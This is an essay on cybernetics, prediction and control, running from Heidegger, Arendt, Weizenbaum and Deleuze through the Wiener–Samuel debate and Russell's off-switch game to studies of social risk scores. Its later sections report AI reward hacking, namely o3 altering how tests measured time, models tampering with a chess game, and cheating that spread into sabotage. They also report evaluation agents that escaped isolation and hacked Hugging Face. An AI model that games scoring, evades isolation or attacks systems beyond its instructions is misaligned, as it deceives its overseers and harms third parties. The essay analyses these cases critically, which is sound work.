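Heidegger said that cybernetics treated people, for the time being, as "a disturbing factor" in such a scheme, much as a driver who stops to look at the view might upset a traffic model's predictions. He expected planners to deal with the disturbance by redefining freedom as something they could steer. For example, a worker might be free to choose any shift on the scheduling office's list.

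Heidegger thought this came from a change in how things appear to us. In his view, people had come to see things as stock that must be "makeable, deliverable, and replaceable at any time", rather than as objects with a character of their own. Seen this way, a forest is a supply of timber and the forester a supply of labour, both available to order.

Wiener feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else, whereas Heidegger thought that nobody was in control. Heidegger said that man is the servant of the power that drives technology, even though technology's successes make him look like its master. In the *Seminar in Le Thor 1969*, he called man technology's "plaything".

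Rindzevičiūtė cites Debora Hammond, a historian of systems theory, who complains that critics treat cybernetics as mechanistic and deterministic although it grew out of work on chance. Her complaint is no better a reply to Heidegger than it was to Galison. Heidegger's "disturbing factor" is something the calculation fails to predict, and a planner can admit this failure and still think of people only as a source of error.

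A more damaging objection is that it is hard to say what evidence would count against Heidegger's claims. He said in 1965 that the dominance of cybernetics was assured, but the word fell out of common use from the 1970s. A defender can reply that he meant a way of thinking, and Rindzevičiūtė agrees that the model of predictive control survived the name. Yet the Soviet network failed because particular ministers defended particular offices, which doesn't look like the work of a single irresistible power. Heidegger acknowledged that his claims might seem unproved assertions, but he questioned whether this kind of thinking required proof at all.

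Heidegger's theory also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Caygill describes the first part of the *Spiegel* interview as a long and cautious account of what he did under National Socialism. He therefore had an obvious interest in a history in which nobody is in control. This is a reason to be suspicious of the theory, but it doesn't refute it. In practice, the theory differs from the view of Wiener, who thought a scientist could at least refuse to hand over a paper. Polt (2015) writes in *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing* that Heidegger thought any attempt to break the system by force of will would only continue the habit of control. Heidegger recommended reflection, and saw a possible role for art in drawing attention to what nobody can plan.

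Heidegger's complaint about narrowing is clearest in his 1967 Athens lecture. In Polt's summary, people who try to make society predictable come to live among institutions they made themselves, and each person stays confined to possibilities "computed by and for him". For instance, if a city's planners forecast more cars and build more roads, the roads may bring the cars, and before long few people can live there without one.

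But calculation can also add possibilities. A family that hears a flood forecast, for example, can save its belongings. Heidegger needed a way to distinguish forecasts that remove choices from those that add them, and he didn't supply one.

### What people begin together

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had studied with Heidegger and fled Germany in 1933, was more definite about what control would destroy. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she divided active life into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking, keeps us alive and has to be done again each day. Work makes things that last, such as tables. Action is what people do and say with one another, and it can start something new.

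Hannah Arendt seldom mentioned cybernetics by name, but she criticised automation based on it at length, according to Rindzevičiūtė, who draws on *Cybernetic Muse*, Brian Simbirski's 2016 study of Arendt and automation. *The Archimedean point* places Arendt's thinking among postwar fears about nuclear weapons and uncontrollable technology. It also challenges readings that explain her thinking mainly by her earlier analysis of totalitarianism.

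Machines already impose their own rhythm on the people who use them. *Hannah Arendt on machinic rhythms and their power to consume our autonomy* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes a passage in which Arendt says that the motion of the process governs this kind of work, rather than the worker's effort or the product he wants. Marx and Engels had hoped for full automation, which would remove the worker from the process. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Machine-Man and Man-Machines in the Last Stage of the Laboring Society* (2013), they saw complete automation of the factory as the only escape from alienation.

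Arendt feared that automation would produce "a society of laborers without labor", as quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Attention and the Moral Life*, and wrote that surely nothing could be worse. She thought modern people had forgotten the higher activities that would make free time worth having. That claim is the weakest part of her case. By her own account, Aristotle's free ways of life excluded slaves, craftsmen and merchants. If machines did the labour, everyone might have the time for politics that a few Athenians had. She gave no evidence that people would waste it, and the civil rights movement and student revolts of the next ten years suggest that many would not.

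Her argument about action is stronger. Anyone who acts does so among other people who can also act, so even the person who begins something can't know where it will lead. In December 1955, for example, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, planned to stay off the city's segregated buses for one day. They stayed off them for 381. (The example is not Arendt's.)

She thought statistics were bound to miss this. Statistical laws hold for large numbers or long periods, so a deed that changes history shows up only as a deviation from the trend. Wiener could have answered that his theory only ever offered probabilities, and that forecasters can estimate how often boycotts happen and how long they usually last. That answer works for boycotts in general but less well for the first of its kind, because a forecaster can give a probability only to an outcome that somebody has thought of.

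Arendt also worried that scientists can prove the truths of modern science in formulas and machines but can no longer express them in ordinary speech. This matters when forecasts guide a government, because citizens can argue with a minister who explains why he expects a shortage, but they would find it much harder to dispute a forecast whose only explanation is a model's weights.

Arendt thought that prediction could come to succeed. Near the end of the book, she wrote that the trouble with the theories of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies only outward behaviour, was "not that they are wrong but that they could become true". Here she has moved from the complaint that prediction is false to the complaint that it narrows people. The difference matters because the first complaint implies that predictions should have a poor record, while the second implies that their record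 should improve as people become narrower.

A calculation (not Arendt's) shows how. Suppose a music service offers a listener equal numbers of jazz and folk tracks, and she is one and a half times as likely to play a jazz track as a folk one. In the first week, 60% of what she plays will be jazz. Each week after that, the service offers the two genres in the proportions she played the week before. Jazz rises to 69% of her plays in the second week, 77% in the third and 98% in the tenth. A forecaster who always predicts jazz goes from being right 60% of the time to 98%, though the listener's taste hasn't changed.

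The narrowing comes from how the service uses the forecast. If it always splits a fifth of what it offers evenly between the two kinds, jazz settles at about 83%. Perdomo warns that a predictor may look good because it influences what it predicts. That applies here too, so nobody can answer Arendt by citing high accuracy.

### What a judge knows

Joseph Weizenbaum came to the subject as a programmer. In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, rearranged the words around it by a fixed rule, and returned them as a question. If someone typed that her mother ignored her, ELIZA might ask her to say more about her family, without having what we would call an understanding of mothers.

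Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who had written a similar program, suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was shocked less by anything the program could do than by how readily intelligent people took it seriously.

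In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He opposed replacing a person with a computer in any task that calls for respect, understanding or love, including psychotherapy. He also thought judges' decisions should be left to people. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered, "Nothing." Weizenbaum called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity".

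USC repeats McCarthy's account that he and Marvin Minsky needed a name for the field they were launching with a conference in 1956. He later said he chose "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics. In his review *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), he called Weizenbaum's work "moralistic and incoherent". He argued that vehement and vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse, because somebody will have to decide which research a vague principle forbids.

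McCarthy had found a real weakness in Weizenbaum's argument, which moved between two reasons. The first was that a computer can't understand people because it hasn't lived a human life. Better machines may weaken that claim. The second was that a person judged by a machine is wronged even when the verdict is correct. This reason doesn't depend on what machines can do, but Weizenbaum defended it more by expressing horror than by argument.

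His account of how computers let people avoid responsibility did supply material for an argument. During the Vietnam War the American armed forces secretly bombed Cambodia, and false reports in the Pentagon's computers recorded the raids as attacks on South Vietnam. Admiral Thomas Moorer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained that they had become "slaves to these damned computers", though people had entered the false reports. A defendant who loses in court is entitled to reasons from someone who has to stand behind them, and a machine's output doesn't give him such reasons even when it is correct.

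The argument is weaker for therapy. Colby's group was thinking of hospitals with too few therapists, where patients might otherwise get no therapy. A patient who knows what the program is and still wants to use it isn't obviously suffering an indignity. The argument is stronger if a hospital uses the program as a reason not to hire therapists, or if the patient has no more choice about using it than a defendant has about his judge.

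### Control without walls

In "Postscript on the Societies of Control", a few pages published in May 1990, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that the way societies control people was changing. His friend Michel Foucault had described societies that discipline people by enclosing them, first in the family and then in the school, the barracks, the factory and sometimes the prison. Each place had its own rules and shaped people as a mould shapes metal. Deleuze thought these enclosures were breaking down and being replaced by continuous adjustment, like a mould that changes its shape from one moment to the next.

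Deleuze gave ordinary examples of control. Firms were replacing fixed wages with pay that varied with merit, and continuous assessment was replacing the examination. He also borrowed an example from the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who had imagined a city where each resident carries an electronic card that raises the barriers to streets and buildings. The card may not work on some days or at some hours. Deleuze said that what counts is the computer that tracks where everyone is, not the barrier.

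This is close to feedback as Wiener defined it. An annual examination measures a pupil once, too late to change that year's teaching, while a weekly score allows a small correction every week. Frequent small corrections usually control a system better than rare large ones, so if Deleuze was right, the new method would be gentler and more effective. He added that control now deals with "dividuals", by which he meant people split up into data, rather than with whole individuals. A bank sees one part of someone's data, an insurer sees another, and neither needs an opinion about the whole person.

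Deleuze's complaint holds even if no forecast is right, because the computer Guattari imagined could follow a crude rule and still control where people go. Deleuze also doesn't need Heidegger's view that nobody is in charge, since somebody programmes the barriers.

He oversimplified history by treating the old institutions as finished, even if they would take a long time to disappear. The number of people in American prisons and jails rose from about 1.1 million in 1990 to about 2.3 million in 2008. Computers have often supported enclosures rather than replacing them, by helping officials decide whom to lock up and whom to release.

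Deleuze also declined to say which system was harsher, since he thought each one frees people in some ways and enslaves them in others. Most prisoners would rather wear an electronic tag, which would let them sleep at home and keep a job. But a prison sentence usually has an end date, and people finished school before they entered the barracks. Under continuous control, Deleuze wrote, one is never finished with anything. A score recalculated every week, for example, continues indefinitely unless the people who run it set an end date.

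## Could a learning machine escape its maker's control?

Deleuze assumed that somebody programmes the barriers and knows what they will do. Wiener doubted that this would hold once machines could learn. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. *Science* published the article on 6 May 1960, a few months after he gave a version of it as a lecture in Chicago.

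Wiener attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who believed this also tended to think that people would always be able to correct a machine. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's draughts (checkers) program at IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play.

### Too fast to correct

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but they may do so only after it has finished its task, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. Learning makes this worse because the machine changes how it chooses, and its designers can no longer follow how it reaches its conclusions.

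Wiener compared the operator of a learning machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles work, but he can't stand up because he can no longer sense his body's position. An off switch is likewise little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener had always said that control needs feedback, and here he applied this to the operator.

Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. To use invented figures, a factory making 50,000 bottles a day would pile up about 9 million in those six months if people had stopped buying them. Halving either the factory's speed or the delay would halve the waste, so the waste depends on how fast the machine works compared with how fast its owner finds out.

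### Goals carried out literally

Wiener also used "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs about a talisman that grants wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener thought that magic in such stories is dangerous because it grants wishes literally. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had already used the story in a 1949 article for *The New York Times*, which never printed it. In it, he wrote that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

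His most serious case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what a country wanted, a machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". For example, a rule that gave ten points for each enemy base destroyed and took away only one for each city lost at home would reward losing several cities to destroy one base, which no government wants.

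Such a rule lacks "know-what", Wiener's term in *The Human Use of Human Beings* for the ability to decide what our purposes should be. He complained that Americans were proud of their "know-how" and neglected know-what. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about the mechanism and hardly at all about the music. A learning machine can provide know-how, but somebody still has to decide what purposes it should serve.

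In his 1960 article, Wiener warned that before people use a machine that acts too quickly for anyone to step in, and whose actions nobody can undo, they should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want and not just something that resembles it. This is the article's most quoted sentence, but people often leave out the condition about speed and irreversibility. The condition matters because a badly stated goal does much less harm in a machine that people can stop in time.

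The owner of the bottle factory could have prevented the surplus by programming the factory to stop when the warehouse was full, but people can add such a rule only for a mistake that somebody has foreseen. They often discover what they forgot to ask for only after they see the result.

Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing, because a slave has wishes that conflict with his master's and the bottle factory had none. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought that nobody could be completely both. He imagined that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He thought that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines rule people, was coming nearer. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes Butler's fiction as having become reality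 in Wiener's article. Wiener was more cautious, and expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of thinking for a long time.

### How the draughts program learned

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked at least three moves ahead, and sometimes as many as 20. The program could not examine every possible game, because that would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, and a computer checking three billion a second would need 10²¹ centuries. It scored the positions it could reach and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the move worst for the program.

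The score was a sum of terms, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. Samuel wrote the list, but he didn't tell the program how much weight to give each term, or even whether a term was good or bad for the player.

To find the weights, the program compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead. Suppose it first scores a position at +2, from +6 for mobility and −4 for control of the centre, but looking several moves ahead gives +5 (the numbers are not Samuel's). The first score was too low, so mobility should probably get more weight and the centre less. The program kept a running record of how well each term agreed with such corrections, and used it to set the weights. When a term had ranked last eight times, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and tried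 another.

The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that Alpha would not stay stuck.

In the first 28 games the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the top position. Samuel compared one early fault to the oscillations that a long delay causes in an electrical feedback circuit. He also found that bad play by the opponent often misled the program. After he made some changes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. He reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could play better than the person who wrote it.

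That was not a very high standard. After 28 games the program still couldn't win with two kings against one in a certain corner of the board. Samuel later reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still couldn't outplay the masters.

Samuel fixed one term himself, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's task. He noted that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" draughts, trying to lose its pieces, and would get better at losing them with practice. These details of the design bear on Wiener's argument more than the results do, because learning makes a machine better at pursuing whatever goal it has, including a wrong one.

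Samuel gave the other detail in a footnote. The program was designed to make its first scores agree with its later ones. It could have done this perfectly by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes, but the scores would not have shown who was winning. The fixed term for pieces prevented this. Samuel had seen that his program could meet the target he had set without learning anything about draughts, which was very close to what Wiener was about to warn of.

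### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, except when it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

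This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, but it doesn't address the example of the bottle factory, which can ruin people without having a will of its own. The owner asked for as many bottles as possible and the factory made them, so the only intention involved was his.

"Put in" also has two meanings. Everything the draughts program did followed from its instructions and the games it had played, so in one sense Samuel and his opponents had put it all in. But Samuel hadn't put in the weights, and he wrote in his own paper that he didn't know them. Knowing that a result must follow from your instructions doesn't help you foresee it. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) correctly repeated that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program, a claim Wiener could have agreed with.

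Wiener wrote that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel's better reply would have been that a machine can beat its maker and still be under his control, just as a teacher who loses to her pupil at draughts hasn't lost control of the pupil. Samuel could print out the leading weights at any time and step in by hand if the learning went wrong. The program used only 16 weights, most of them for features he had defined himself, so he probably knew more about why it made a move than many players know about their own moves. The program did show that a designer needn't know what a machine will learn. Wiener needed to establish that, but it is a much weaker claim than that the machine escapes its maker's control.

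According to Hong, American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. This growth helps explain why the public took an interest in a dispute about machines playing draughts. Many people feared for their jobs, and newspapers reported both Wiener's warning and IBM's reply.

Samuel never changed his mind. In comments drafted for an editor of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. Yet in the same comments he endorsed Wiener's statement, from around 1952, that the danger of machines was that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory fits that description well. The two men were arguing partly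 about whom to blame. Samuel was right that a machine's owner can't excuse himself by blaming the machine, but holding the owner responsible doesn't stop the machine from making bottles.

### More than the designer knows

Ashby had already argued in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952) that a machine could do better than its maker if it had a source of random variation and a way of keeping whatever worked. He compared this to natural selection, which has produced animals that nobody designed.

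A simpler example than chess is a man who has forgotten the four-digit code for his lock. He can build a machine that tries codes at random until the lock opens. The machine will find a code that nobody gave it, and the man only has to supply a way to test whether the lock is open.

An open lock and a won game are clear tests. But if the test is the number of bottles produced, a machine that searches well will find ways to pass that too. So Ashby's argument supports Wiener in a way Ashby may not have intended, because the more the machine finds out for itself, the more the designer's influence depends on choosing the right test.

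In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea much further in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

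Whether there would be an explosion depends on how hard each redesign is. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them could fit within four years. If each takes two years, only two could. Good gave reasons for expecting fast progress, but he couldn't measure how the difficulty would grow. His remark about docility also recalls Wiener's intelligent slave, because people who have to ask the machine how to control it must already trust its answer.

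### A machine that is unsure what we want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, has done much to revive Wiener's sentence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the field's usual method was exactly what Wiener had warned about, because designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn about it from what people do.

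A machine designed only to serve its owner's interests, but unsure what would serve them, would have a reason to let her switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose a factory's control system is considering an extra night shift. It estimates a 60% chance that the shift is worth £10,000 to the owner and a 40% chance that it will cost her £10,000. If the system goes ahead without asking, the expected gain is £2,000. If it asks first, and she knows which case it is, she will stop it whenever the shift would do harm. The expected gain rises to 60% of £10,000, or £6,000, so the system should ask.

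The result depends on her judgement. If she is wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth £2,000, the same as not asking. If she can only guess, asking is worth £1,000, and by its own estimate the system would do better to ignore her. Wiener's problem of speed applies here too, because an owner who can't follow what a fast machine is doing may have to guess. A system that is already certain what she wants also gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. Under Russell's proposal, stating the goal correctly is less critical, but people still have to understand the machine's plans well enough to judge them.

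### Playing for the score

For most of the time since 1960, learning machines did too little on their own to test Wiener's prophecies, though Freethink concludes that the prophecies didn't come true. By 2025, companies were giving AI systems long programming tasks, and researchers could check whether the systems did what people wanted or only what the scoring rule rewarded.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes got high scores by exploiting the scoring system. When asked to make a program run faster, for example, the model altered how the test measured time. METR found such behaviour in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) in one set of tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (less than 1%) in a larger and more varied set. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see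 exactly how the scoring worked in the first set.

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result in chess. Researchers at Palisade Research told several models to win against a very strong chess program. Some of the newer models often tried to tamper with the game instead of playing it, while older ones did so only after a hint that ordinary play would fail. Any model that played fairly was almost certain to lose, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does show that "win" didn't fully specify what the researchers meant by a game of chess.

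Wiener imagined a machine that, as in "The Monkey's Paw", carries out a wish literally because nobody has told it the rest. In these cases, however, the model could describe the user's purpose correctly and still act on something else. When METR asked o3 whether the user would have wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no ten times out of ten. Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough if training has rewarded high scores however the system obtained them.

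There is some evidence that clearer instructions help. In a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the researchers added a sentence or two during training saying that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This finding fits Wiener's argument that incomplete communication about the purpose leads to bad results.

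### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

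METR's own investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

The timing closely fits Wiener's argument. OpenAI did not know whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, and the public did not get a detailed account until late August, about six weeks after the attack began. OpenAI could act against the agents once it knew about them. Until then it lacked the information it needed, like Wiener's patient who had healthy muscles but could not sense where his legs were.

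The apparent motive also fits his argument about goals, though less securely. The people who ran the evaluation wanted to measure what the agents could do, but the agents seem to have pursued the scorer itself. Samuel could have called this a subsidiary intention, derived from an instruction to do well. Even if that description is accurate, it would not have reassured Hugging Face. But METR had to infer the motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not reveal what produced their behaviour.

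This was also a hacking evaluation, so the agents were already looking for ways into computer systems. An agent that books flights or sorts invoices has much less reason to break into anything, and we can't tell from one incident how often such agents would go beyond their instructions. OpenAI lost control of the agents for several days before people regained it. That is less serious than Butler's catastrophe, but much more serious than losing to a machine at draughts.

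## Do systems that score people bear out the old worries?

Most prediction systems that affect people's lives are much simpler than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They give each person a score, which an official or a fixed rule then turns into a decision. Such scores are older than cybernetics. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess rated Illinois prisoners seeking parole by counting how many of 21 favourable facts, such as a regular work record, applied to each.

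### How a risk score is made

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, follows the usual steps. The state's education department started with the records of past pupils whose outcomes it already knew. For 13- and 14-year-olds scored in the 2020–21 school year, these were pupils who had been in the same grade between 2011 and 2016. The department chose on-time high school graduation as the outcome to predict, and a program looked for patterns linking it to more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income, race and school size. The resulting model gives each new pupil a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of graduating on time.

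The department also set a threshold of 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 either way. It labelled pupils who scored below about 0.755 high risk, those above about 0.815 low risk, and the rest moderate risk. It had picked the threshold to get a suitable number of pupils in each group, so the labels didn't mark any natural boundary between them. Somebody at the school then decided what to do, if anything. As in Samuel's draughts program, the computer found the weights for a goal that people had chosen.

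The outcome a model predicts is often a stand-in for something nobody has measured. Wisconsin wanted to find the pupils who most needed help, but predicted their risk of not graduating instead. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its records show only arrests and convictions. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two districts commit an offence in a given year, and that the police arrest 60% of the offenders in one district and 30% in the other. The records will show arrest rates of 6% and 3%, so a model will rate people in the first district as twice as risky. It will predict arrests accurately, but more data of the same kind won't correct its mistake about who commits crimes.

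Social scientists call this a problem of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that agencies work through a set of written questions about validity when they decide whether to build a tool.

### How well can lives be predicted?

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data on 4,242 American families, each with a child born in a large city around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each family, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction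 and material hardship. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

The organisers measured success by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it is when guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race, marital status and education when the child was born, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9.

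A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. In an invented example, a model flags a tenth of families, and 20% of these are later evicted, compared with 4.4% of the rest. Its R² is only about 0.04, but a charity with a little money to help with rent would still find it useful. A landlord who turned away the flagged families would be wrong about four in five of them.

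The Challenge covered few outcomes and used the methods of its time. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly or steadily, such as the parents' marriage, the child's height and the household's income. The chosen models' median gain in R² over a model with a single variable was only 0.01.

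Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, but agencies often need to predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. They have also used only half of their sample so far. But in one way their test was easier than real use, because they trained and tested the models on children of the same generation. A working system has to apply what it learned from earlier people to later ones, the same difficulty Wiener had with his steel figures.

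Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They combined the interviews with a standard way of dividing a forecast's error into two parts. One part comes from differences between families whose records look the same, and the other from failing to learn the right odds from the cases available.

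Suppose that 20% of the families with a certain record are evicted (again an invented figure). The best forecast for each of them is 20%, and its average squared error is 0.16. If a model has learned from too few cases and predicts 30%, the error rises to 0.17. Training on more cases can remove only the extra 0.01. Reducing the 0.16 requires new information about the families, and nobody can record an accident or a job offer before it happens.

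*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested how much larger data sets help. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of 1,382 people, and others had government register data on about 4 million people to learn from.

| | Best survey model | Best register model |
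|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child that the model found | 66% | 64% |
| Share of people the model picked out who did have a child | 91% | 55% |
| Combined score (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but the register model did no better when both made predictions about the same people. Survey answers from about a thousand people were at least as useful here as records on 4 million. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A forecast based on that answer alone had a combined score of 0.64. A government can usually ask people about their plans, which Wiener's gunner could not do with the pilot.

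A language model and another model designed for sequences of life events each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the best conventional method. Using data on more than about 100,000 people added little. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, contraception and carrying a pregnancy to term. Even if everything else in their simulation were known perfectly, the score on the registers could not have exceeded about 0.88 to 0.96. Biological chance therefore explains some, but far from all, of the error.

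Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *LifeSentence*. They trained a language model on written lists of events from the lives of about 65,000 Germans. It predicted the right kind of next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. But some of these events follow from rules, as when the end of military service follows its beginning, and predicting the next event is easier than predicting someone's circumstances six years later.

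Language models may also extract more information from what people write. *Large language models predict cognition and education* made its predictions from essays by British children born in 1958, and they were about as accurate as predictions from genetic data or expert assessment, or more accurate. It cautions that the results may not carry over to pupils today.

### Wisconsin's warnings

Wisconsin's scores were more accurate than one might expect from the Challenge. About 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. Given a pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the score would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues attribute this accuracy largely to segregation. Most high-risk pupils live in a few poor cities, and five schools out of more than 500 produce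 a tenth of the state's dropouts, so a pupil's school is already a good predictor of whether they will graduate on time.

The scores underestimated everyone's chances of graduating, especially those of White pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 0.35 and others around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these White pupils first.

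Ranking high on the list can also harm pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who thought the Milwaukee schools she had attended had probably considered her high risk. She said of the system, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." The department issued new scores every year, which resembles the continuous assessment that Deleuze described. A false alarm can help or hurt a pupil, depending on what the school does with it.

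If a warning that a pupil won't graduate gets the pupil enough help to graduate, it makes itself false, like Merton's suicidal prophecy. To see if this happened, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below a risk threshold, who differed in little except their label. Being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect.

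One possible reason is that schools had little idea how to act on the scores. The department advised them to attend to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no set instructions and didn't systematically record what they did. The department therefore ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without the feedback that Wiener thought control required.

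Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They built one model with all the data and another with only the data about schools and districts, and compared the 11% of pupils that each model rated most at risk.

| Pupils rated most at risk | Model with all the data | Model with schools and districts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |
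| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |

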